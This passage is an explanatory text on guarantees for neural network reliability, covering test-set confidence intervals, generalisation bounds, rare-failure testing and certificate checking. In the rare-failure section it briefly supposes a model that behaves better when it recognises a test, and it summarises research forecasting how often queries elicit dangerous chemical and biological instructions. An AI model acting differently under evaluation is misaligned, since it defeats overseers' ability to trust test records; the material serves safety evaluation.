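Claim 3 is that a network's accuracy holds on new examples from the same source as its training data. The simplest way to check this is with a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. A test set provides a proved guarantee about accuracy if its examples are independent, come from the source that matters and did not influence the network.

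### The precision of a test set

Suppose a network is wrong on an unknown fraction *p* of the inputs that its source produces. An engineer can estimate *p* by drawing *n* labelled examples, running the network on them and counting the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is far from *p*.

To prove it, let *S* be the number of mistakes minus the expected number, *np*. For any positive *t*, the chance that *S* reaches *n*ε is at most the average of e^(*tS*) divided by e^(*tn*ε), because a positive quantity cannot often be far above its average. The examples are independent, so the average of e^(*tS*) is a product of *n* factors, one per example. By calculus, each factor is at most e^(*t*²/8), whatever *p* is. The chance is therefore at most e^(*nt*²/8 − *nt*ε). This bound is smallest at *t* = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2*n*ε²).

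The same limit applies to measured rates that are too low, so the chance of being off by ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136. If the network gets 500 of them wrong, its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many examples.

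The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or anything else about the network, so it applies equally to a five-unit network and a large language model. It is also conservative, because it has to hold for every *p*. When the error rate is near 5%, a standard approximation gives about ±0.4 points instead of ±1.4. Neither calculation gives much information about failures so rare that the test set contains none.

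### Reused and leaked test sets

Developers often test many networks and keep the one with the best score, which may be partly due to luck. To allow for this when testing 1,000 networks, we can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them. This changes ln(40) in the formula to ln(40,000) and widens the interval from ±1.4 to ±2.3 points. The wider interval covers all 1,000 networks at once, including the one the developers keep.

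This calculation is valid only if the developers choose the 1,000 networks before seeing any test results. If they use each result to design the next network, they have to count every network they might have designed. Even if each test revealed only whether the new network beat the old one, 1,000 tests could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of results, and the interval would be about ±19 points.

In practice, reuse seems to do much less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had reused the original test sets for years. Networks that scored better on the old images generally also scored better on the new ones, so most of the progress on the old test sets was real.

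Dependence between examples can be a bigger problem. If 10,000 test images are frames from 100 videos, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the network may get all the frames in a video right or all of them wrong. The test set then carries about as much information as 100 independent examples, for which the interval is ±14 points.

For language models, it is hard to check that the test had no influence on training, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text that may include published test questions and their answers. A model that answers 70% of new questions correctly will score 76% if a fifth of the test questions have leaked and it has memorised their answers. A larger test set doesn't help, because it measures the inflated score more precisely.

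Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can reveal contamination. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to show larger drops. Many leading models showed little or no drop. So a high score on a public test isn't necessarily inflated, but questions the developer has never seen give a buyer better evidence.

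### A guarantee from the training examples alone

Labelled examples can be expensive, so it would be useful to get a guarantee without setting any aside. Such a guarantee might also explain why trained networks do well on new data. It is hard to get because training selects the network for its fit to the same examples that the guarantee would have to rely on. This is the same problem as picking the best of 1,000 networks, but with far more candidates, since a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings.

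The solution is to divide the permitted chance of error, δ, unequally. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that describes each network by a string of bits, in such a way that no network's string is the beginning of another's. If a network's string has *b* bits, we give it a share of δ × 2^(−*b*). For codes of this kind, the shares add up to at most δ. We only need to guard against a training error that is too low, so we set e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to the network's share and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network's true error rate exceeds its training error by at most

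√((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

This description-length bound holds for all networks at once, so it holds for the one that training finds, whatever method found it. Using a test set corresponds to having a list of one network, which needs no description, so *b* = 0.

The table applies the formula to 60,000 training examples with δ = 0.05.

| Description of the network | Bits | Largest gap between true and training error |
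|---|---|---|
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 13.6 |
| The longest description with a gap below 1 | about 173,000 | 1.0 |
| A highly compressible network | 10,000 | 0.24 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 13.6 on the gap is uninformative. The bound can be informative only if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. With a 10,000-bit description and a training error of 1%, it limits the true error to 25%.

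In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes how to compute such a bound. After training the network, one puts its training error and compressed file size into the formula, with a small correction because the file's length also has to be encoded. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this kind to show, with at least 95% confidence, that the error of a network with millions of weights was at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

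That figure is respectable, but a test set of 10,000 images would give a much more precise estimate of the error rate. The researchers may also use some of the training examples to choose the code, provided they calculate the bound from the others. This can make the bound much smaller, but the examples left for the calculation then serve partly as a test set.

### Networks that memorise random labels

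Older bounds depended on how many functions a network could represent, not on the one training found. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why such bounds cannot explain the success of large networks. They replaced every training image's label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so random guessing is right 10% of the time.

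| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels in only a little more time than they took to learn the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted images of random noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised, so the networks were memorising the wrong labels while still learning from the right ones.

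A bound that depends only on the network's layout, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. Since it must allow for 90% error on random labels, it must allow for the same error on true labels. This rules out bounds based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a type of network can fit under every possible labelling, and bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks can fit random labels on average.

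Weight decay and similar restraints on training do not explain the difference either. Inception generalised fairly well without them and could still memorise random labels with weight decay. Memorising doesn't require a very large network. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights that can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the Inception network in the table.

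The description-length bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no such set of labels has a much shorter description. A network that reproduces them all needs a description about as long, so its bound is above 1. The bound for true labels can be much smaller, because a network with a short description may be able to fit them.

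### The case against uniform convergence

After 2016, many researchers looked for bounds that depend on the weights that training reaches, often through their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on networks that classify handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell to about 37% of its previous value, but the bounds became nearly five times larger. The weights moved further when there were more examples to fit, which increased the bounds by more than the extra data reduced them. These runs used one example per training step, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

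Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the proof technique behind such bounds. It requires training error and true error to be close for every network on a list at once. One can shorten the list by removing networks that training would never produce, but they constructed an example in which the technique fails even when the list contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of them very accurate.

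In the example, each input has a signal part, which reveals its class, and a noise part made of very many random values. Training takes one step, which adds each training input in class +1 to the weights and subtracts each one in class −1. The predicted class of an input is the sign of its weighted sum.

- For a new input of class +1, the signal contributes +4 to the sum and the noise contributes little, because it is unrelated to the noise in the weights. The answer is right.
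- For a training example of class +1, the noise contributes about +32, because the weights contain a copy of it. The answer is right again.
- If we reverse the sign of that example's noise and leave its signal alone, the noise contributes −32. The total is −28, and the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a dataset on which the classifier is always wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a few unlikely datasets, but here nearly every dataset is the reversed version of another likely one. The bound on the gap between training error and true error must therefore be almost 1, although the classifier's true error is almost zero.

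Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even with 60,000 training points. They conjecture that deep networks learn a simple overall boundary with tiny irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities make this kind of bound useless, even though they hardly affect how the network classifies new inputs.

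Their proof does not cover training with explicit restraints such as weight decay. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction, but they argue that all existing techniques are effectively two-sided. In the linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights would leave a classifier with very few weights and a good bound. A user could deploy this smaller classifier, although its bound would not explain why the original one works.

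### Bounds for stochastic networks and language models

The first useful bounds for large networks also applied to modified networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They modified the networks to draw their weights at random for each prediction, and used PAC-Bayes theory to bound the average error.

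Randomness helps because it lets the weights be described in fewer bits. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well for any value within a window of width 0.1. There are 20 such windows, so specifying the right one takes about 4.3 bits, compared with 32 bits for an exact value. The formula replaces description length with a measure of how far the final distribution of weights is from one chosen before training. Dziugaite and Roy trained the random network to minimize the bound itself. Wilson notes that their bounds were vacuous when the labels were noisy, as they should be.

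Bounds are harder to obtain for language models for two further reasons. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent examples, and the usual loss has no upper limit because a model can give the correct next token a probability near zero. One way to limit the loss is to mix a little uniform guessing into every prediction. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and guessing makes up 1% of the mixture, the loss on a token cannot exceed about 22 bits.

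Wilson cites 2024 work by Lotfi and colleagues that overcomes these difficulties and gives non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a bound is non-vacuous if it is below 15.6 bits per token, the loss from guessing uniformly. This is a low standard for a useful language model.

Large language models have an advantage here because they train on so much text. Consider a model with 70 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits each and trained on 2 trillion tokens. If we could count every token as an independent example, the description-length formula would limit the gap in next-token error to 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the compressed image network above, whose description was 14 million times shorter. Wilson reports that some of these bounds get tighter as models grow, and that Finzi and colleagues used them in 2025 to account for the scaling laws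 of language models.

All these bounds limit the compressed model's average error in predicting the next token, on text from the same source as the training text. They do not limit how often the model gives a false answer to a question, and they do not apply to a chat assistant made by training the model further on different data.

### No free lunch and the preference for simple functions

The description-length bound is small only if a network with a short description fits the data, and no mathematical result guarantees that such a network exists. The no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise by averaging over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

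If each of the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is labelled yes or no, there are 16 possible labellings. A learner that has seen the labels of the first three inputs can rule out all but two labellings, which differ only on 11. Whatever it predicts for 11, it is right under one and wrong under the other. The same argument works for any number of inputs, so averaged over all possible labellings, every learning method is right on half of the unseen inputs, which is no better than guessing.

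Most possible labellings look like the random labels of Zhang and colleagues, but in real tasks a label such as "cat" depends on an image's content in a regular way. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on structure that many kinds of real data share. They mention that word frequencies follow similar curves in many languages, and that images and text are both built from parts within parts.

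The usual explanation for claim 3 is therefore that real data follow fairly simple rules and training tends to find simple functions. Here a simple function is one with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

Wilson argues that this makes generalisation much less mysterious than people claim, and that the same behaviour appears in far simpler models. One example is a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of *x*. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on *x* but 32,768 on *x*¹⁵. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line. When the data are pure noise, it uses its high powers to fit the noise exactly. It can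 therefore memorise anything, like the networks in the random-label experiments, yet it fits simple data sensibly. In another experiment, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every dataset size tested.

Wilson applies the same reasoning to double descent. As a network gets wider, its test error may fall, then rise as the network becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again. Linear models show the same curve. Beyond the size needed for an exact fit, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and wider networks tend to end up with simpler ones.

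### Replies to Wilson

Researchers disagree about what makes trained networks simple. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, suggests that training algorithms favour some of the perfectly fitting functions over others. Wilson thinks the network's design matters more. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until they found a set with low loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. He attributes this to simple solutions taking up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. The evidence is striking, but guessing weights is feasible only on very small problems, so gradient descent may still matter more on large ones.

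Simon and colleagues, citing Wilson, accept that networks have a bias towards simple functions, but they object that this explanation is incomplete until someone shows how the network's design, the training process and the data produce the bias. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes another unsolved problem, predicting when fitting noisy data perfectly will be harmless. The paper describes double descent itself as mostly understood. But outside simple least-squares models there is no general way to tell harmless cases from harmful ones, and real cases often fall in between. An engineer with noisy labels therefore can't rely on the bias towards simplicity to cancel the effect of the noise.

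The online essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* still calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for older approaches based on PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence. That judgement is convincing for bounds that depend on a network's layout or the size of its weights, but less so for bounds on compressed networks, which separate true labels from random ones and are sometimes small. Wilson's case is strongest as an explanation of why good generalisation is possible. It can't predict a network's accuracy before training, because its bound depends on the file size and training error of the finished network.

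### Distribution shift

Every guarantee in this section assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples used to calculate it. Distribution shift, which is any difference between the two sources, invalidates the Hoeffding interval, the description-length bound and the PAC-Bayes bounds, however many examples they are calculated from. Zhao treats it as a separate problem that the standard theory of generalisation can't solve on its own.

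Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night-time ones. On a test set with 5% night-time images, its accuracy is about 98%. In winter, when half the images are taken at night, accuracy falls to 89.5%, although the network is unchanged and performs as well as before in each condition. An engineer who knows the new proportions can correct the estimate by using them to weight the daytime and night-time accuracies.

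No such correction is possible for a kind of input that the test set doesn't contain, but if such inputs are rare, they can't raise the error rate by much. If a tenth of the inputs are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. An error rate of 2%, for example, could rise to 11.8% if the method got every new input wrong.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. They therefore expected the new images to come from nearly the same source as the originals. Yet accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drop, because the Hoeffding interval for the original test's 50,000 images is ±0.6 points. The researchers concluded that the new images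 were slightly harder.

In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the difference to how Recht and colleagues had selected the images. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images by how often human annotators agreed with the label. Each image had only a few annotators, so this measurement was noisy, which led them to accept harder images than they intended. After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained. A small flaw in a careful attempt to copy the source had shifted accuracy by several times the width of the interval. A hospital that buys a network tested on another hospital's scans has much less reason to assume that the sources match, and would need to test the network on a sample of its own scans.

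## Bounding rare failures by testing

Claim 4 is that serious failures are rarer than a stated rate. The obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a serious failure. The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the run, what the tester knew beforehand, and whether the tests were independent.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on an unknown fraction *p* of its inputs. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a surprise, and we can rule out every *p* for which its chance is below 5%. The limit is where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is

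*p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

A network that passes 10,000 trials could therefore still fail on 3 inputs in 10,000. At ten million uses a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show which. The rule's limit of 0.03% is still much tighter than the 1.2% that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same result.

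To get the limit down to one failure a day, the developer needs 30 million clean trials, which is three days' worth of use. The same ratio holds for any period, so ruling out more than one expected failure a year takes three years' worth of clean trials. Somebody also has to judge the outputs, and at one a minute, 30 million would take one person about 250 working years.

### One failure in a billion hours

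Civil aviation has a much stricter target for critical airliner systems, usually less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so the target is not unreasonably strict. When they wrote, the target formally excluded software faults. The certification standard required good development practice instead, because its committee had found no method for estimating the probability of such faults with enough confidence.

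Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure per ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

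Their calculation is far more favourable for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. With one input a month in service and ten a second in testing, the average wait falls to 16 days. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second in service, so testing it at that rate saves no time. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs are accurate. If that program overlooks some kind of failure, a billion clean trials provide no evidence about that kind of failure.

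Developers usually repair the faults that testing finds, and Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the resulting improvement in an experimental program. Its failure rate per input had dropped from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.

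Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault. This is a greater worry for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one answer changes weights that it uses for many others.

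### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that represents what the assessor believed before the tests. Each trial without a failure then shifts probability towards lower rates.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who starts with no preference among failure rates. After a system has run for *T* hours without failure, this assessor gives it a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of running another *t* hours without failure. When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half, so the assessor must see 10⁹ hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of running another 10⁹.

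A favourable prior allows a shorter test only because the assessor's confidence then comes from the prior instead of the test. In one of their examples, the assessor wants to be 50% confident that a system will survive a million hours after testing it for a thousand. This assessor has to be about 46% confident before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points. A good record on earlier projects is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the assessor had no earlier view of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

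But a very simple design or a proof of correctness can support a different belief, that the software has no faults at all. Salako and Muhammad (2025) include this case in their analysis in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, building on earlier work by Strigini and Povyakalo.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is free of faults and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. Let *u* be the chance that faulty software would pass the test. It would pass the test and then survive an equal number of uses with probability *u*². After a clean test, the overall chance of surviving as many uses again is

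(0.9 + 0.1*u*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*u*).

The assessor doesn't know *u*, but even the least favourable value, about 0.49, gives 97.4%, compared with 50% for an assessor with no prior evidence. For ten times as many uses as trials, the worst case is still about 93%, and it never falls below 90% however long the software runs.

This argument is the best reply to the pessimistic calculations, but it seldom helps with a trained network, because even a network that is right 99% of the time has already failed on some inputs. A single failure rules out perfection, and the assessor's remaining beliefs then put no useful limit on the failure rate, which could be close to 1. The argument is better suited to a simple component placed around the network, such as a few lines of code that cap the recommended dose.

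### Conservative Bayesian inference

The last example used conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the tests, and the assessor claims only that conclusion. In this example, that prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability on failure rates low enough for the software to have passed the tests, but high enough for it to fail soon afterwards.

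Salako and Muhammad compared this with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their conservative assessor divides the failure probabilities into three ranges, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The assessor gives each range the same probability as the uniform prior does, but assumes nothing about how that probability is spread within the range. The table shows how many trials each assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed.

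| Failures seen in testing | Trials needed, uniform prior | Trials needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If no trial fails, the conservative assessor needs ten times as many trials as one who uses the uniform prior. The uniform prior's advantage comes entirely from the detail within the ranges, which an assessor may have chosen only because it simplified the mathematics. Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but a prior chosen for convenience can appear to reduce it even without such evidence.

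The table also shows the effect of a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that after a developer repairs the fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

Another way to reduce the testing is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that rate. Other safeguards must then supply the rest of the required reliability, and they must not fail in the same situations as the software. A second program written by a separate team is weaker protection than it appears, because some inputs are hard for both programs. Two networks trained on similar data probably share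 many of their failures too.

### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor is not quite sure that the trials are independent. Their model has two parameters, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure follows a failure. When that probability is 1, every trial has the same result as the one before, so if the first trial succeeds, all the rest do too. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

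Salako and Zhao gave their assessors a 5% belief that successive results tend to agree, and another 5% that they tend to alternate. Conservative confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at first rose with each clean trial, almost as it would with independent trials, but later peaked and fell towards zero. A longer clean run makes a high failure rate less plausible if the trials are independent, but not if their results always agree. In the worst case, constant agreement therefore becomes the better explanation of a very long clean run. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results that suggest the effect is much milder when the assessor gives some probability to the software being perfect.

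Tests on sampled inputs may not bound how often a neural network fails when a user wants it to fail, because he will not draw his inputs from the source that the tester sampled. He can search for weak spots and retry promising prompts. If a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden answer, sending it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Inputs also change after release, and even a small change matters when the target failure rate is low. The 10,000 clean trials set a limit of 3 failures per 10,000 uses. If one input in a thousand is of a kind that the tests never included, and the network fails on all of those, they add 10 failures per 10,000 uses.

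If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record can't bound how often it fails in use, because the record describes only its behaviour during tests. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The rule of three counts every clean trial the same, even if the model avoided a dangerous answer only by luck. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take into account how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, in a small test. They then forecast how high this probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

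The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Let *Q* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For a broad class of distributions, −ln *Q* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, once *n* is large enough. In the made-up example below, the factor is one half.

| One query in | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability of at least |
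|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A test of 1,000 queries would support only the first two rows. Sampling one answer to each query would probably reveal no failure, but the trend predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in seven attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

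They tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. Most of these experiments measured one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to 900-fold. Other experiments, on the chance of at least one harmful answer, went up to 500,000 queries.

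When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

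The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, sampling whole answers and checking them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but too low for a safety guarantee.

The overall risk can also be high even when the forecast for the worst query is low. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the overall risk separately. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20.

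Unlike the rule of three, the method has no proved error rate, because ten points can't establish that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and they tested less than a thousandfold for the worst query. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and they say that handling users who adapt their queries to the model is an open problem. As one partial remedy, they propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on real queries after release and updating the forecast as the queries change.

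## Checking each output instead of the algorithm

A user can learn from a test record how often a network fails, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. For some tasks, the user can check the answer directly. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, whether the factors came from an algorithm, a neural network or a guess.

In the general pattern, a heuristic searches for an answer and a small checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects it, so the user has to trust only the checker. The heuristic often also supplies a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm that one answer is right.

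Checking each output is worth doing only if it takes less work than finding the answer. If the checker had to solve the problem again, the user could keep the checker's answer and drop the heuristic. The guarantee also covers only the answers that pass, so a heuristic that fails on most inputs will leave the user with few answers, all of them correct.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a claimed product *C*. The checker sets each entry of a vector *r* to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It then computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications in total. If *C* is the true product, the two vectors always agree.

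Suppose *C* is wrong. Then the difference *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *D*ᵢⱼ. Entry *i* of *Dr* is a sum that includes *D*ᵢⱼ times *r*ⱼ. Whatever the other coin tosses were, the two possible values of *r*ⱼ give different sums, and at most one of them is zero. So each trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns 51 instead of 50.

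| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The probability that twenty independent trials all miss an error is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For *n* = 10,000, the trials take about 6 × 10⁹ multiplications, compared with 10¹² for computing the product.

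As with the Miller-Rabin test, the limit holds even if an adversary designed the wrong answer, provided the checker tosses the coins after receiving it. If the checker reused the same 20 vectors every time, someone who knew them could construct a wrong matrix that passes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, so a checker for rounded numbers has to allow a small difference and will miss errors smaller than that.

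### Certificates for optimisation and logic

Suppose a workshop earns 30 euros on a table and 20 on a chair. A table takes two hours and one plank, a chair takes one hour and one plank, and the workshop has 100 hours and 80 planks. A solver proposes 20 tables and 60 chairs, for a profit of 1,800 euros. It is easy to check that this plan stays within the limits. To show that no plan does better, the solver supplies a multiplier for each limit, in this case 10 for both:

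- 10 times the labour limit gives 20 × tables + 10 × chairs ≤ 1,000.
- 10 times the plank limit gives 10 × tables + 10 × chairs ≤ 800.
- Adding these gives 30 × tables + 20 × chairs ≤ 1,800.

The left side of the last line is the profit, so 1,800 is the maximum. The multipliers solve the dual of the linear program, and a theorem guarantees that matching multipliers exist whenever the linear program has an optimum. The simplex method computes them as it finds the answer. A user can then use them to confirm the answer even if the solver has bugs.

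A certificate can also limit how far an answer can be from the best one. The worst-case theorem about 2-Opt covers all maps, but for 1,000 cities it guarantees only that the tour is at most about 22 times as long as the shortest. For random points in the plane, comparing the tour with its Held-Karp lower bound typically shows that it is within about 5% of the shortest. This comparison covers a single map, but the haulier doesn't need a guarantee for any others.

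When a SAT solver finds a formula satisfiable, the certificate is the satisfying assignment. If the solver reports that no assignment works, it can output its learned clauses as a proof. Take the four clauses "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*". The first line of the proof is the new clause "*x*". To check it, the checker sets *x* to false. The first two clauses then force *y* to be both true and false, so the checker accepts the line. With *x* true, the last two clauses also force *y* to be both true and false, which completes the proof.

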